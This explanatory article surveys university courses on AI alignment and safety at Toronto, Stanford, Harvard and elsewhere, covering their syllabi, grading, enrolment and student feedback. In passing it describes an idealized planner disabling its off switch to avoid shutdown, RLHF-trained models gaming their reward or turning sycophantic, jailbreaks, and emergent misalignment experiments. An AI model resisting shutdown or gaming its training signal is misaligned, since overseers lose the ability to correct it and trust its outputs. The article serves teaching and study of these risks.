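# University courses on AI alignment and safety, and whether they should be required

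## Roger Grosse's alignment course at Toronto

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI safety is the wider study of preventing harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, robustness (whether a system keeps behaving well on strange or hostile inputs), misuse, and oversight (how people check and correct what a system does). Since about 2023, faculty and researchers at several universities have taught dedicated courses on these subjects, nearly all of them optional.

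An elective is a course that a student may choose but can graduate without, even if it counts towards a requirement. A required course is a named course without which nobody completes the degree. There is also the embedded module: safety material inside an existing technical course, which students meet whether or not they came for it. Chris Maddison, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, taught one in a winter 2025 course on large models. Maddison (2025), in *Safety*, took up cases where people don't trust their own preferences, have no optimal behaviour to train a model on, or can't measure a model's safety without causing harm. (The course around that lecture was itself an elective, so the embedding only went so far.)

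An alignment elective reaches only the students who choose it, while core courses such as introductory machine learning and neural networks reach most future practitioners. If the people who build AI systems need this material, even an excellent elective could miss most of them.

One early elective was CSC2547, which Roger Grosse taught to graduate students at Toronto in winter 2024. Grosse is an associate professor of computer science at Toronto and works on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of his research has dealt with how neural networks change during training. He now applies that work to alignment, which seems to him the most important thing to work on, given the speed of AI progress. His account of the stakes therefore comes from someone already persuaded of the subject's importance.

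### Which risks the course was about

Grosse told his students that AI research had so far mostly been about making things work, and that it was time to ask what happens if it succeeds. He began with harms that follow directly from what designers build a system to do. Analysing the data of millions of consumers threatens privacy, and automated decisions about people raise questions of fairness. Software that makes convincing images and text helps people spread misinformation, automation can put people out of work, and military AI can start an arms race. Grosse called all of these pressing and worth serious effort, but they were not his subject.

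He discussed the risks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds, meaning one system that can perform competently across many different domains. He thought chatbots were arguably a primitive example. Generality brings risks in areas that nobody designed the system for and that a tester might not think to check, such as biotechnology, cyberwarfare and autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. He also thought that systems built in the next few years could plausibly pursue goals with no human watching. Generality and autonomy together enlarge what he called the "attack surface", a computer security term for all the places where something can go wrong.

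The line is less clear than it seems. A general-purpose chatbot has no narrow intended use, since its makers offer it for almost everything. If a user asks it for help with a pathogen, the bad intention is the user's, so this is misuse, and a model more faithful to the user's wishes would make it worse. Autonomy makes alignment in the strict sense necessary, because a system that acts for long periods without a person checking has time to do damage if its goals differ from its designers' intentions. Grosse listed how well the concept of alignment fits language models among the things the class needed to figure out.

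### Idealized agents

Roughly the first half of the course covered mathematical models of very powerful AI. Grosse chose this approach because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can often prove precise statements about an idealized version, then change the assumptions and see whether the conclusions still hold. He acknowledged that real systems would differ from the models in crucial ways.

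An optimal planner is an agent that has a model of how its actions lead to outcomes, receives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and always picks the plan with the largest expected total reward, $E[\sum_t r_t]$. The definition leaves out the limits of real software, such as computing time and bad guesses, so it isolates the effect of pursuing a goal well.

Universal induction does the same for learning. The usual version, Solomonoff induction, predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced the items so far. Each program of length $n$ bits starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so if a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one counts eight times as much. No computer can fully carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish, but it works as a standard of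 ideal prediction. The researcher Marcus Hutter's theory combines prediction with planning by describing an agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and acts to maximize expected reward. He discussed the theory in a technical conversation on the podcast Cartesian Cafe (2024).

Such models help with a question that most newcomers ask, which is whether the operator wouldn't just modify a misbehaving AI or shut it down. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, a course outline on AI much smarter than humans, includes this question near the top.

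Suppose an optimal planner can earn 1 point per step for 10 steps. (The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Grosse's materials.) Its operator will switch it off after step 3 unless it disables the off switch, which would lose it 1 point. The planner collects 3 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so it disables the switch.

Nothing in that set-up rewards the planner for surviving. The points could stand for paperclips or cured patients and the arithmetic would be the same, because the planner loses seven steps of whatever it is scoring if it is shut down. It would give up anything less than 7 points to prevent the shutdown, even if the shutdown were not certain. If the operator will use the switch only with probability $p$, leaving it alone is worth $10 - 7p$ on average, and disabling it still scores higher whenever $p$ is above one in seven. Researchers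 call the general pattern instrumental convergence. MIT's *Week 4*, a unit on threat models for fellows studying AI safety, describes it as the tendency of a wide range of possible goals to lead to the same dangerous subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

Following Grosse's recommendation to change an assumption, we can add a 7-point penalty for touching the switch. Disabling the switch then yields 2 points and accepting the shutdown yields 3, so the planner accepts the shutdown. But if the job takes 100 steps instead of 10, disabling the switch yields 92 points, while accepting the shutdown still yields 3. A fixed penalty works only if the designers have correctly guessed how much the planner would gain by disabling the switch.

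A critic would do better to question the premise that the system maximizes one fixed score over its whole run. It's far from obvious that a chatbot does this. The example shows that if a system plans this way, people can't assume they will be able to switch it off, but it leaves open which real systems do.

### Language models

Roughly the second half turned to practical techniques for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

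It included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers, and their choices train a second model to predict which answers people will like. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. But the score is only a stand-in for what people want. MIT's *Week 2*, from the same programme for fellows, warns that a system trained this way can still exploit shortcuts or optimize for looking good, in increasingly sophisticated ways. This is a milder form of the worry from the first half of the course, since the more strongly a model is trained to raise an imperfect score, the more the imperfections matter.

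Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model arrives at an output. *Achieving alignment*, a December 2023 University of Toronto article that cites Grosse's work in the area, says this is needed because a model may have billions of parameters and researchers aren't always sure what happens between input and output. Grosse's students studied mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside the network that produce a behaviour.

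Robust harmlessness means that a model keeps refusing harmful requests even when users write prompts designed to break the refusal. Scalable oversight deals with the harder case where the model is better at the task than the person checking it. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), which describes a newer Toronto course on the mathematics of AI safety, gives some of the proposed methods, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, or breaking a task into pieces small enough for an evaluator to check.

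Grosse also planned to combine language models with social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. RLHF needs something like it because the people who compare answers disagree. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting can't pick a best answer. Whoever designs the training process has to decide how to settle such cases, and so chooses whose preferences count. Northwestern has since devoted a whole course, *COMP_SCI 496*, to applying social choice to alignment, particularly RLHF. It is for doctoral students in computer science and others with the instructor's permission.

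### Lectures, seminars and a class of guinea pigs

The University of Toronto (2024) scheduled the class for Mondays from 10:10 to 1:00, with part of the third hour held in reserve in case discussion ran over. Students did two written homeworks, presented a paper and completed a final project. A search did not turn up the weekly schedule, reading list or assignment weights.

Grosse combined student presentations with lectures because the literature was uneven. Robustness and mechanistic interpretability had plenty of ordinary research papers, so students presented and discussed them. He lectured on other topics, which had no such papers. The field had developed mostly outside mainstream academia, and many of its founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers would find hard to absorb or evaluate. Where he could, he used the sort of papers published at NeurIPS, a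 leading machine learning conference, and elsewhere he offered advice on how to interpret the available material.

Grosse called the course's organization "very experimental", since nobody had taught most of these topics in a course like this, and thanked his students for being the guinea pigs. He acknowledged that a graduate course is supposed to pass on the norms and strategies of research in its field, but people in alignment were still working those out. He also said that judging the risks of a system that doesn't exist, and whose design nobody knows, takes different skills from the ones computer scientists spend years developing.

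It would have been hard to make a course in that state compulsory in January 2024, but the supply of teaching material has since improved. The newer Toronto course that the Fields Institute describes has a suggested textbook (Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*), an intensive curriculum, and lecture notes from three universities, including Grosse's own.

### The fifth course, by one count

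Grosse wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the fifth time anyone had taught the subject as a regular course at a major university. Three of the other four dated from the previous six months. He didn't name the four.

*Teaching*, by the computer scientist Elad Hazan, lists an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment that he gave at Princeton in fall 2023. It covered AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory. A University of Utah class on human-AI alignment, also in fall 2023, combined the study of systems that learn from people with a research project or an in-depth literature review, according to its *Course Syllabus*.

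The count depends on which courses are included. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value-Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2021) lays out a summer seminar on the subject for philosophy students, which Grosse's own university had offered two and a half years earlier. Grosse may have included it among his four, or he may have counted only technical courses. "Fifth" is best read as an informed estimate. His remark about a burst of new courses in late 2023 is better supported, since the Princeton and Utah classes fit it.

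### Who could take it, and what came after

CSC2547 is an advanced topics course whose subject changes with the instructor and the year. The University of Toronto's catalogue entry, *CSC2547H*, lists "safety implications of ML" among several possible themes, including efficiency and foundation models, and recommends at least one earlier machine learning course. Under the department's 2024–25 rules, undergraduates could take a graduate course only with permission, in exceptional circumstances.

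The course was entirely elective for graduate students. According to the University of Toronto's *2026-2027 Graduate Course Descriptions* (2026), research master's students choose four half-courses from at least two subject groups. The applied master's degree has two required courses, neither of them in machine learning. Students on its computer science track can count only one course from the group that contains AI and machine learning, so a student who chose alignment could not also count introductory machine learning.

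The course has not run again. A list of Grosse's past teaching on the University of Toronto website shows the alignment course once, in winter 2024, followed a year later by CSC413, on neural networks. The University of Toronto's *2024-2025 Fall/Winter Graduate Course Timetables* (2024), which include a preliminary plan for 2025–26, show no repeat. The code CSC2547 returned in winter 2026 for a course on formalized mathematics taught by Sushant Sachdeva. The University of Toronto's *Summer 2026 Timetable* (2026) lists neither the code nor Grosse for 2026–27. No source gives a reason. A topics course depends on one person's interest and availability, so it can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

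Courses on the harms that Grosse set aside have fared better. The department scheduled one on the ethics of AI in both fall 2024 and fall 2025, and one on algorithmic fairness for summer 2026 and again for winter 2027. Alignment has reappeared in the mathematics department. Yevgeny Liokumovich's "Mathematics for AI Safety", the course that the Fields Institute hosts, runs from September to December 2026, in person and online, with room for 60 students. It has no formal prerequisites and bases the whole grade on a research project. It is a new course, though some of its topics overlap with Grosse's, including RLHF, scalable oversight and mathematical models of agency.

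No enrolment figure or cap turned up for Grosse's class, and later timetables give only a rough idea of its scale. Between fall 2024 and winter 2027 the department listed nine machine learning topics courses with caps from 15 to 60 and a median of 30, though actual classes may have been smaller. In fall 2026 the graduate course on neural networks has 100 places.

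## Stanford's introductory AI safety course

Stanford began offering CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, a few months after Grosse taught his graduate course. CS120 was for a wider audience and focused more on systems already in use, while Grosse spent half his course on systems that don't exist yet. Max Lamparth created CS120 while he was a postdoctoral fellow. He trained as a physicist and works on the interpretability and robustness of language models. In a *Fellowship Spotlight* interview with Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, he said the course covers why it is hard to ensure that AI systems operate as people intend.

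The course first ran in spring 2024 under two codes, CS120 in computer science and STS 10 in science, technology and society. Partway through that first run, Lamparth, who created the course, told CISAC that the double listing had helped attract a broad audience with diverse opinions and that student feedback so far had been positive. No published student evaluations were found.

### From preferences to oversight

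Stanford scheduled 19 sessions for the course's second run in autumn 2024, with Lamparth leading 13 and guests leading 6 (Stanford, 2024). The stated aim was to prepare students to critically assess and contribute to safe AI development. Students would do this mainly by reading computer science papers on current solutions and their limits. The course distinguished problems in a particular model from systemic problems, which depend more on how people and institutions use AI.

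After an opening lecture on what "safe AI" means, Lamparth spent two sessions on human preferences and how to encode them in a system. A guest, Sang Truong, then covered efficient ways to align and evaluate language models. Lamparth next discussed the influence of training data, then robustness.

His lecture on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse) in Stanford's winter 2025 course on AI governance gives an idea of how he explains the subject. He named two main ways that safety training fails. First, developers train a model both to be useful and to refuse harmful requests, and a clever prompt sets these goals against each other. Second, safety training may not carry over to inputs unlike those it covered, even though the model can answer them.

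The autumn 2024 course had two sessions on interpretability. One dealt with cases where researchers have full access to a network and can study its internal workings, and the other with "black box" cases, where they can see only inputs and outputs. Guest speakers covered decision-making in safety-critical applications, the validation of AI systems, and alignment with several values at once. In mid-November, Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate in computer science, spoke about technical AI governance.

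Lamparth did not take up what intelligence is and whether it "wants" anything until 21 November, in the third-to-last session. He had lectured on the problems with anthropomorphizing AI the week before. The final session was on scalable oversight. Grosse had started with idealized agents pursuing goals, so the two courses approached the subject from opposite ends. Lamparth's order seems easier for beginners, who can test claims about a chatbot themselves but must take much of what they hear about a superintelligence on trust.

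Stanford told students that white men in rich countries had written much of the recent work on existential risk, and that the course had deliberately drawn on a wider range of scholars. According to *Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a self-directed learner working through CS120, the first week's reading was a 2021 paper by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz. They argue that technical fixes are too narrow and that AI safety has much to learn from sociological studies of complex technology.

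### How choices become a score

The lectures on preferences dealt with a problem at the centre of RLHF: people can say which of two answers they like better, but a training algorithm needs a number to maximize. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. (The schedule lists only lecture titles, so Lamparth may have explained it differently.) It gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

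$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training works backwards from choices to scores. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 73 choose A. The loss for each vote is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the current scores gave to that vote. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, which averages 0.58. With no gap, the loss is 0.69 for every vote. A gap of 3 gives A too high a probability, so the 27 votes for B each have a loss of 3.05 and raise the average to 0.86. The average is lowest at a gap of $\ln(73/27)$, almost exactly 1.

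In practice, a neural network computes the score from the question and the answer, so it can also rate answers that nobody has compared.

This process loses a lot of information. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 fit the votes as well as 2 and 1, and the votes can't show whether both answers were good or both were dangerous. The score also can't distinguish 100 people who each lean mildly towards A from 73 who always want A and 27 who never do. If A is a blunt medical prognosis and B a gentle one, a model trained to maximize the score will learn to be blunt with everybody.

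Disagreement can also make the scores uninformative. In the earlier voting example, the three raters' majority preferences form a cycle, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair split two to one.

People may have chosen A because it was correct, or only because it sounded confident and they had no way of checking it. Lamparth told the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, in an interview that when people can't verify an answer, the signal learned from their judgment is "hard to pin down and easy to game". He attributes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence to how developers train these systems.

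None of this requires mathematics beyond exponentials and logarithms. A first-year student can work out what information a reward score loses, though they would need a machine learning course before building a reward model.

### Getting in, and getting a grade

According to *Courses*, a list from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, basic knowledge of machine learning "helps but is not required" for the STS 10 version. No other statement about prerequisites turned up. The course number 120 fits an introductory course, since Stanford has used 100 to 199 for basic undergraduate computer science.

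Lamparth set aside the second session of autumn 2024 for an optional recap of machine learning. He later reused a CS120 lecture as the optional introduction to Stanford's governance course. The lecture covered terms such as neural networks, classification, fine-tuning and stochastic gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains most networks), and the teaching team strongly recommended it to students with no background in AI. CS120 students who had never read a research paper got a list of guides to reading one.

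Attendance was compulsory, and students took a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings, with seven days to submit it. A final project counted for a third of the grade, the quality of two peer reviews for a tenth, and the quizzes and anything else for the remaining 57% or so. The project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, to suit students from different backgrounds, so a student could finish the course without training or testing a model. That is reasonable in a class shared with science, technology and society, but it makes completing the course a poor guide to how well a student could make a system safer.

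No enrolment figures were found for any of the three runs. Stanford let its students, postdoctoral and visiting scholars, faculty and staff audit the course, but asked them to check with Lamparth first so that the classroom wouldn't overflow.

### What a graduate seminar can take for granted

Courses elsewhere have mostly been for more advanced students. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026), taught by Scott Niekum, has no formal prerequisites either, but strongly recommends graduate-level machine learning, strong programming skills, linear algebra, probability, multivariate calculus and some familiarity with reinforcement learning. A course without formal prerequisites can therefore be open to beginners, as the STS 10 version of Lamparth's course is, or can call for advanced preparation without enforcing it.

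Niekum used that background to go much deeper into how a system learns what people want. In spring 2026, his students had ten sessions on imitation, reinforcement learning and inferring goals from behaviour before they reached RLHF. Lamparth got to human preferences in the second week. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* was structured like Niekum's course and included one homework assignment on RLHF.

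Courses can also ask graduate students to judge research as their future colleagues would. In Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), taught by Peter Henderson, one student presented a paper, two defended it and two criticized it. The critics had to say which experiments were missing, not just call the existing ones unconvincing. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate, on a scale like the ones conference reviewers use, and saw whether opinions had changed.

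| Course | Year | Level | Prerequisites | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Autumn 2024 | Introductory | None found; machine learning optional in the STS 10 version | Weekly quizzes; project (a third); peer review (a tenth) |
| Stanford MS&E338 | Not stated | Technical audience | Recommended: graduate machine learning and a course on agents | Opinion, review or research papers |
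| Hazan, Princeton COS 597Q | Fall 2023 | Advanced seminar | Not stated | Not stated |
| Princeton COS 598A | Spring 2025 | Advanced seminar | Not stated | Debates 35%; participation 15%; project 50% |
| UMass Amherst CS 690S | Spring 2026 | Graduate | None formal; graduate machine learning strongly recommended | Critiques 20%; homework 20%; quizzes 20%; project 40% |
| University of Utah CS 6960 | Fall 2023 | 6000-level, research-based | Not stated | Homework; paper role-play; research project |
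| Fields Institute shared course | Autumn 2026 | Graduate | None formal | Final project |

The projects differ more than the percentages do. Niekum wanted a novel contribution with empirical results, amounting to about half a conference paper. Stanford asked students in the third run of CS120 to look beyond the assigned reading but told them not to expect to match published work (Stanford, 2025).

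The purpose of quizzes has also changed. UMass Amherst allowed generative AI for everything except short in-class quizzes, which were meant to check that students had understood the readings and homework. CS120's quizzes, which students had a week to complete, would be weaker evidence of understanding today.

CS120 covers some topics that MS&E338, Stanford's more advanced course on superintelligence, leaves out. MS&E338 omits misuse, bias, misinformation, governance and how to combine conflicting preferences. CS120 covered fairness and governance in 2024 and added social choice theory in 2025. A student who took only MS&E338 could learn a great deal about why an AI might resist its operator without learning about whose preferences it should follow.

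### One instructor, three runs

Lamparth changed the 2024 schedule in autumn 2025, adding material on mental health, formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and systems of several AI agents, and cutting interpretability to one session. Stanford lowered the weight of peer review to a twelfth of the grade. The guests included Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, two people from OpenAI and Deb Raji of UC Berkeley.

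The latest run of CS120 on record was in autumn 2025. Stanford's profile page *Max Lamparth* lists the course in spring 2024, autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, and the computer science department's preliminary list in Stanford's *Course Schedule* (2025) also names him as the autumn 2025 instructor. CS120 is missing from the winter 2026–27 list in Stanford's *Course Schedule*, but this means little because its last two runs were in autumn. The autumn 2026 list could not be found, so it is unclear whether the course ran this year or who would have taught it.

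Lamparth created the course as a postdoctoral fellow and continued to teach it after becoming a research fellow at the Hoover Institution. He had senior support from the start, and told CISAC that the course was only possible because of his advisers, the professors Steve Luby, Paul Edwards and Clark Barrett.

A faculty post does not guarantee that a course will continue, either. Grosse held a faculty post, and his alignment course ran once. At Princeton, Hazan taught the subject in 2023 and Henderson taught it in 2025 under a different course code. Niekum's course appears to be the steadiest of the group, since Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists him as teaching it again in fall 2026, to graduate computer science students only.

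The number of people ready to teach the subject probably matters more. Lamparth is the only instructor on record for CS120, though two colleagues each shared a lecture with him in 2025. A successor would at least have his reading lists, slides and many recorded lectures to work from.

If Lamparth stopped teaching CS120 and nobody replaced him, Stanford would still teach parts of the material. Its autumn 2025 course list included Sanmi Koyejo's course on machine learning from human preferences. Its winter 2026–27 list includes a course on validating safety-critical systems taught by Sydney Katz, a guest in both autumn runs of CS120. Both courses are specialized and have higher numbers, so students who had never taken machine learning would lose the technical overview that Lamparth designed for beginners.

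## Harvard's AI safety course and the evidence on demand

Harvard's CS 2881R requires a background in machine learning, which is optional for Stanford's CS120. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI, first taught CS 2881R in fall 2025 and repeated it in fall 2026. According to Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), students needed to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, know machine learning at the level of an undergraduate course, and be able to train a basic neural network in Python.

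Harvard's course has a much fuller public record than Toronto's or Stanford's, including a count of interested students, a complete student evaluation and a long account by the head teaching assistant. It therefore offers the best evidence of the three on how many students want this material.

### Homework Zero

Barak capped the class because computing power was limited and he wanted to keep discussion workable. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he invited students from Harvard, and from MIT under a cross-registration agreement, to fill in an interest form. They then had until 4 August to submit an assignment, Homework Zero, which did not guarantee them a place. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, explains in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that staff chose students based on homework scores, interest and background.

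The assignment was to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first week of the course, trace the idea to Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models on insecure computer code. The models then gave disturbing answers about other things, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Turner and colleagues (2025) got the effect in much smaller models and with other kinds of data, such as risky financial advice.

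The smaller version is cheap enough for homework, partly because of a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A network stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a grid $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains a correction made from two thin grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For example, if $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full training adjusts a million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so training adjusts only 2,000. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment even at rank 1. Barak offered each applicant up to 40 dollars for computing.

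To test for the effect, a student fine-tunes a small model on the bad advice and asks it questions about other subjects. A second model scores the answers for alignment and coherence, and the student compares the scores with those of the original model. The coherence score helps distinguish clear but harmful answers from nonsense, which a model can also produce if training damages it badly enough.

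This entry test shows whether an applicant can get an experiment to run. It also teaches applicants, before the first lecture, that a developer who tested the model only on financial questions would miss most of the damage.

### Four forms for every place

Rinberg counted 274 interest forms for about 70 places, or roughly one place for every four forms. Harvard's official student evaluation, *2025 Fall Individual Report FAS-COMPSCI 2881R-Topics in Foundations of ML* (2025), lists 65 students, while Rinberg gives 69 when he reports the response to his own survey and "~70" elsewhere. No source explains the difference, but it barely affects the ratio of places to forms, which is 24% with 65 students and 26% with 70.

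The 274 interest forms can't be turned into an admission rate, because nobody has published how many of those people completed an application by submitting Homework Zero. If half of them did, 137 applicants competed for about 70 places and about half got in. The form takes a few minutes, while the homework took up part of a summer, so 274 is better read as the number of people who were curious about the course than the number it turned away.

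The forms could also come from students at two universities, and the course was new and taught by someone who worked at OpenAI. A less prominent instructor at a single university might receive far fewer forms. But the prerequisites probably put off some students who would have liked an easier course.

Although CS 2881R is a graduate course, about half the class were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, and Rinberg thought perhaps a fifth of those were working towards doctorates.

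### Thursdays from 3:45 to 6:30

The class met once a week for 2 hours and 45 minutes. Students read papers beforehand on Perusall, a website where they could comment on the text and reply to each other. Barak used their comments to see what had confused them. In the first week they read *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Barak contrasted it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and become superhuman within about five years.

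A lecture by Barak or a guest followed. In most weeks, a group of about four students then spent 15 minutes presenting an experiment on the day's subject. The presentations were voluntary and carried no credit. Barak had worried that the groups would have too little time to make progress, but partway through the semester he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) that they were working well. He also valued the failed attempts, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product.

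In the first experiment presented, a student, Valerio Pepe, tested whether emergent misalignment also works in reverse, so that training a model to behave well in one area improves its behavior in another. He had a small Llama model answer 6,000 bioethics questions with instructions to follow four ethical principles, then trained it on those answers with the instructions removed. Its alignment score on environmental policy questions rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

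Pepe also trained the model on its own answers to ordinary prompts, with no ethics lesson in them. Its alignment score on a different set of questions rose from 76.6 to 87.9. This makes it hard to credit the bioethics for the first result, since training on almost any of its own answers might have helped. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o judged the second test while a copy of the same small Llama model judged the first. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train the model on ordinary answers and test it on environmental policy with the judge from the first test.

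For the mid-semester project, students reproduced one of five suggested papers and added a small twist, such as trying the method on another model. Rinberg liked this because reproducing a paper's main figure is hard to do and easy to grade. The twist kept students from simply pointing an AI coding tool at the original code, though he expected that better tools might one day make the project too easy even with a twist. He also thought that many AI safety papers mostly report that the researchers tried something and it worked, and that universities could do useful work by finding out when such results don't hold.

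The final project required a poster and a paper of five to ten pages in NeurIPS conference style. Students could extend a replication or attempt open-ended research. Staff judged the open-ended work more on its review of earlier work, its tests and its account of how the result might help. There were about 23 projects. Two groups tried to identify an unknown model from its answers to a few questions. Another, listed in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's traits, such as a liking for owls, from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers.

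Students could finish Stanford's CS120 without training a model, but at Harvard even the entry assignment involved training one.

### What the ratings can show

Of the 65 students in the official evaluation, 44 responded and 35 rated the course overall. Their mean rating was 4.43 out of 5, against a department mean of 3.99. Twenty-three rated it "excellent" and one rated it below "good".

Thirty students gave no overall rating. Their ratings would have had to average below about 3.5 to bring the whole class down to the department mean. This is possible, but it would mean they were much less satisfied than the 35 who answered.

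Feedback on students' work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68, and 9 of the 32 students who rated it called it fair or unsatisfactory. Students did not find the course especially hard. Ten called it easy or very easy, 5 called it difficult, and 17 placed it in between. They reported working an average of five and a half hours a week outside class.

Harvard also asked students why they had enrolled and let them select every reason that applied. "Elective" was selected 22 times and "concentration or department requirement" 14 times (a concentration is Harvard's term for a major). The second figure doesn't show that CS 2881R itself is required, because a degree might require several advanced computer science courses but let students choose which ones to take. The admissions process also suggests that the course is optional, since a university can't sensibly require a course and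 then turn students away from it.

The bigger problem with the ratings is selection bias. The students had applied and done homework in the summer, and staff had picked them partly for their interest, so it would be surprising if they had disliked the subject. The department mean also covers other courses, some of which may have had more reluctant students, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the students. Rinberg doubted that it would have gone as well as an undergraduate course, because it relied on students wanting to learn.

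The same caution applies to careers. Eighteen of 32 students said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". But some were already heading towards AI safety. Chooi, for example, was helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group when he enrolled. One student with no great enthusiasm for safety research thought the course was a very good introduction, though it did not change their research direction. That comment is perhaps the most useful for guessing how a less committed class would react.

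### Too shallow, too late and too trusting

Several students wanted more technical depth. One was surprised that the course used no "real math", despite the proofs and information theory in the prerequisites, and others asked for problem sets or more on interpretability. Barak had written during the semester that he always feared students learned less when lectures became too philosophical. The course covered topics as varied as jailbreaks, economics and military AI in 13 meetings. He called it a "tasting menu" whose topics often deserved courses of their own, but he wasn't sure he wanted to change that.

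The complaints about organization are easier to address. Students began their final projects in early November and submitted the papers on 3 December. Some had not known at the start of the semester that there would be projects, and one had already committed to another team project. Grading criteria sometimes arrived after the assignments. Rinberg agreed that future classes should start the projects earlier and see the criteria sooner.

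A more serious criticism was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student who wrote this wanted much more open argument, including with the guest speakers, and thought that putting almost every session on YouTube ensured that discussion never became too controversial. The same passage appears under two questions in the evaluation, so it probably comes from one person.

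Others shared the complaint in a milder form. Rinberg ran his own survey, which 21 of 69 students answered, and summarized the responses with ChatGPT. It found a fairly strong desire for more time to question speakers and contested claims. Only a few students objected to the recording. In the official evaluation, 27 of 29 said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. That counts against the idea that the cameras silenced most of the class, though students who felt free to speak may still have had too little time to do so.

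The recordings also let people outside Harvard follow the course. A simple compromise would be to publish the lectures and switch the camera off for discussion. Harvard had already agreed not to record outside speakers' talks if the speakers asked.

### An instructor from OpenAI

Barak's position on OpenAI's alignment team adds to the worry about industry influence. He disclosed it as a potential conflict of interest on the course page and told students they could take concerns to him, the other staff or the administration. He also said he would count it as a success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

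After four lectures, Barak admitted that he didn't yet know how well he was handling the conflict. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods best. This surprised one reader, because other AI safety programmes had attracted speakers from across the field. Barak replied by listing seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI: three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind, and one each from METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which are research organizations outside the big AI companies. He also said he wanted each guest to build on what students had already seen instead of giving a "canned" talk.

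Barak's list rebuts the charge that students heard only from OpenAI, but it does less to rebut one student's complaint about industry as a whole. The published 2025 schedule, which omits the METR speaker on his list, names ten guest lecturers. Four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. OpenAI employees were the only guests named for the sessions on content policies and on economics, where a company's interests may well differ from the public's.

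Readers of Rinberg's account also discussed this issue. One feared that a course with such close ties to OpenAI would dismiss the dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Barak had, however, scheduled a whole session on it, with readings that included a case against runaway progress. Another reader thought the connection acceptable if the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider the AI companies' conduct highly irresponsible. Whether the instructor does this is a better test than the number of speakers. Barak's notice states his job and where to complain, but does not mention that wider objection.

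### Staffing and the second year

One professor and four teaching assistants ran the 2025 course, or about one assistant for every 17 students. Every project group had to meet with an assistant, and most chose Rinberg, the one most committed to AI safety. He had to limit the meetings strictly to 30 minutes, and he wrote that the course depended on staff willing to give it a lot of time.

Money was a smaller obstacle. Barak arranged reimbursements of about $50 per group for the first project and $500 for the final one. The 23 final projects would therefore cost at most $11,500, and most groups spent much less. A grantmaker commented on Rinberg's post that they might be able to help other universities cover the administrative costs of running the seminar. Rinberg thinks a university without Barak's contacts could manage with less famous guests, but it would still need people able to supervise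 the projects.

Barak rearranged the lectures for fall 2026. He moved recursive self-improvement from the sixth week to the fourth and economics from the ninth to the fifth. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones took the economics session in place of OpenAI's chief economist. Nicholas Carlini, who had lectured in 2025 on attacks against AI models, returned for a session on models' own cyber capabilities. The course still admitted undergraduates, including some in their second year.

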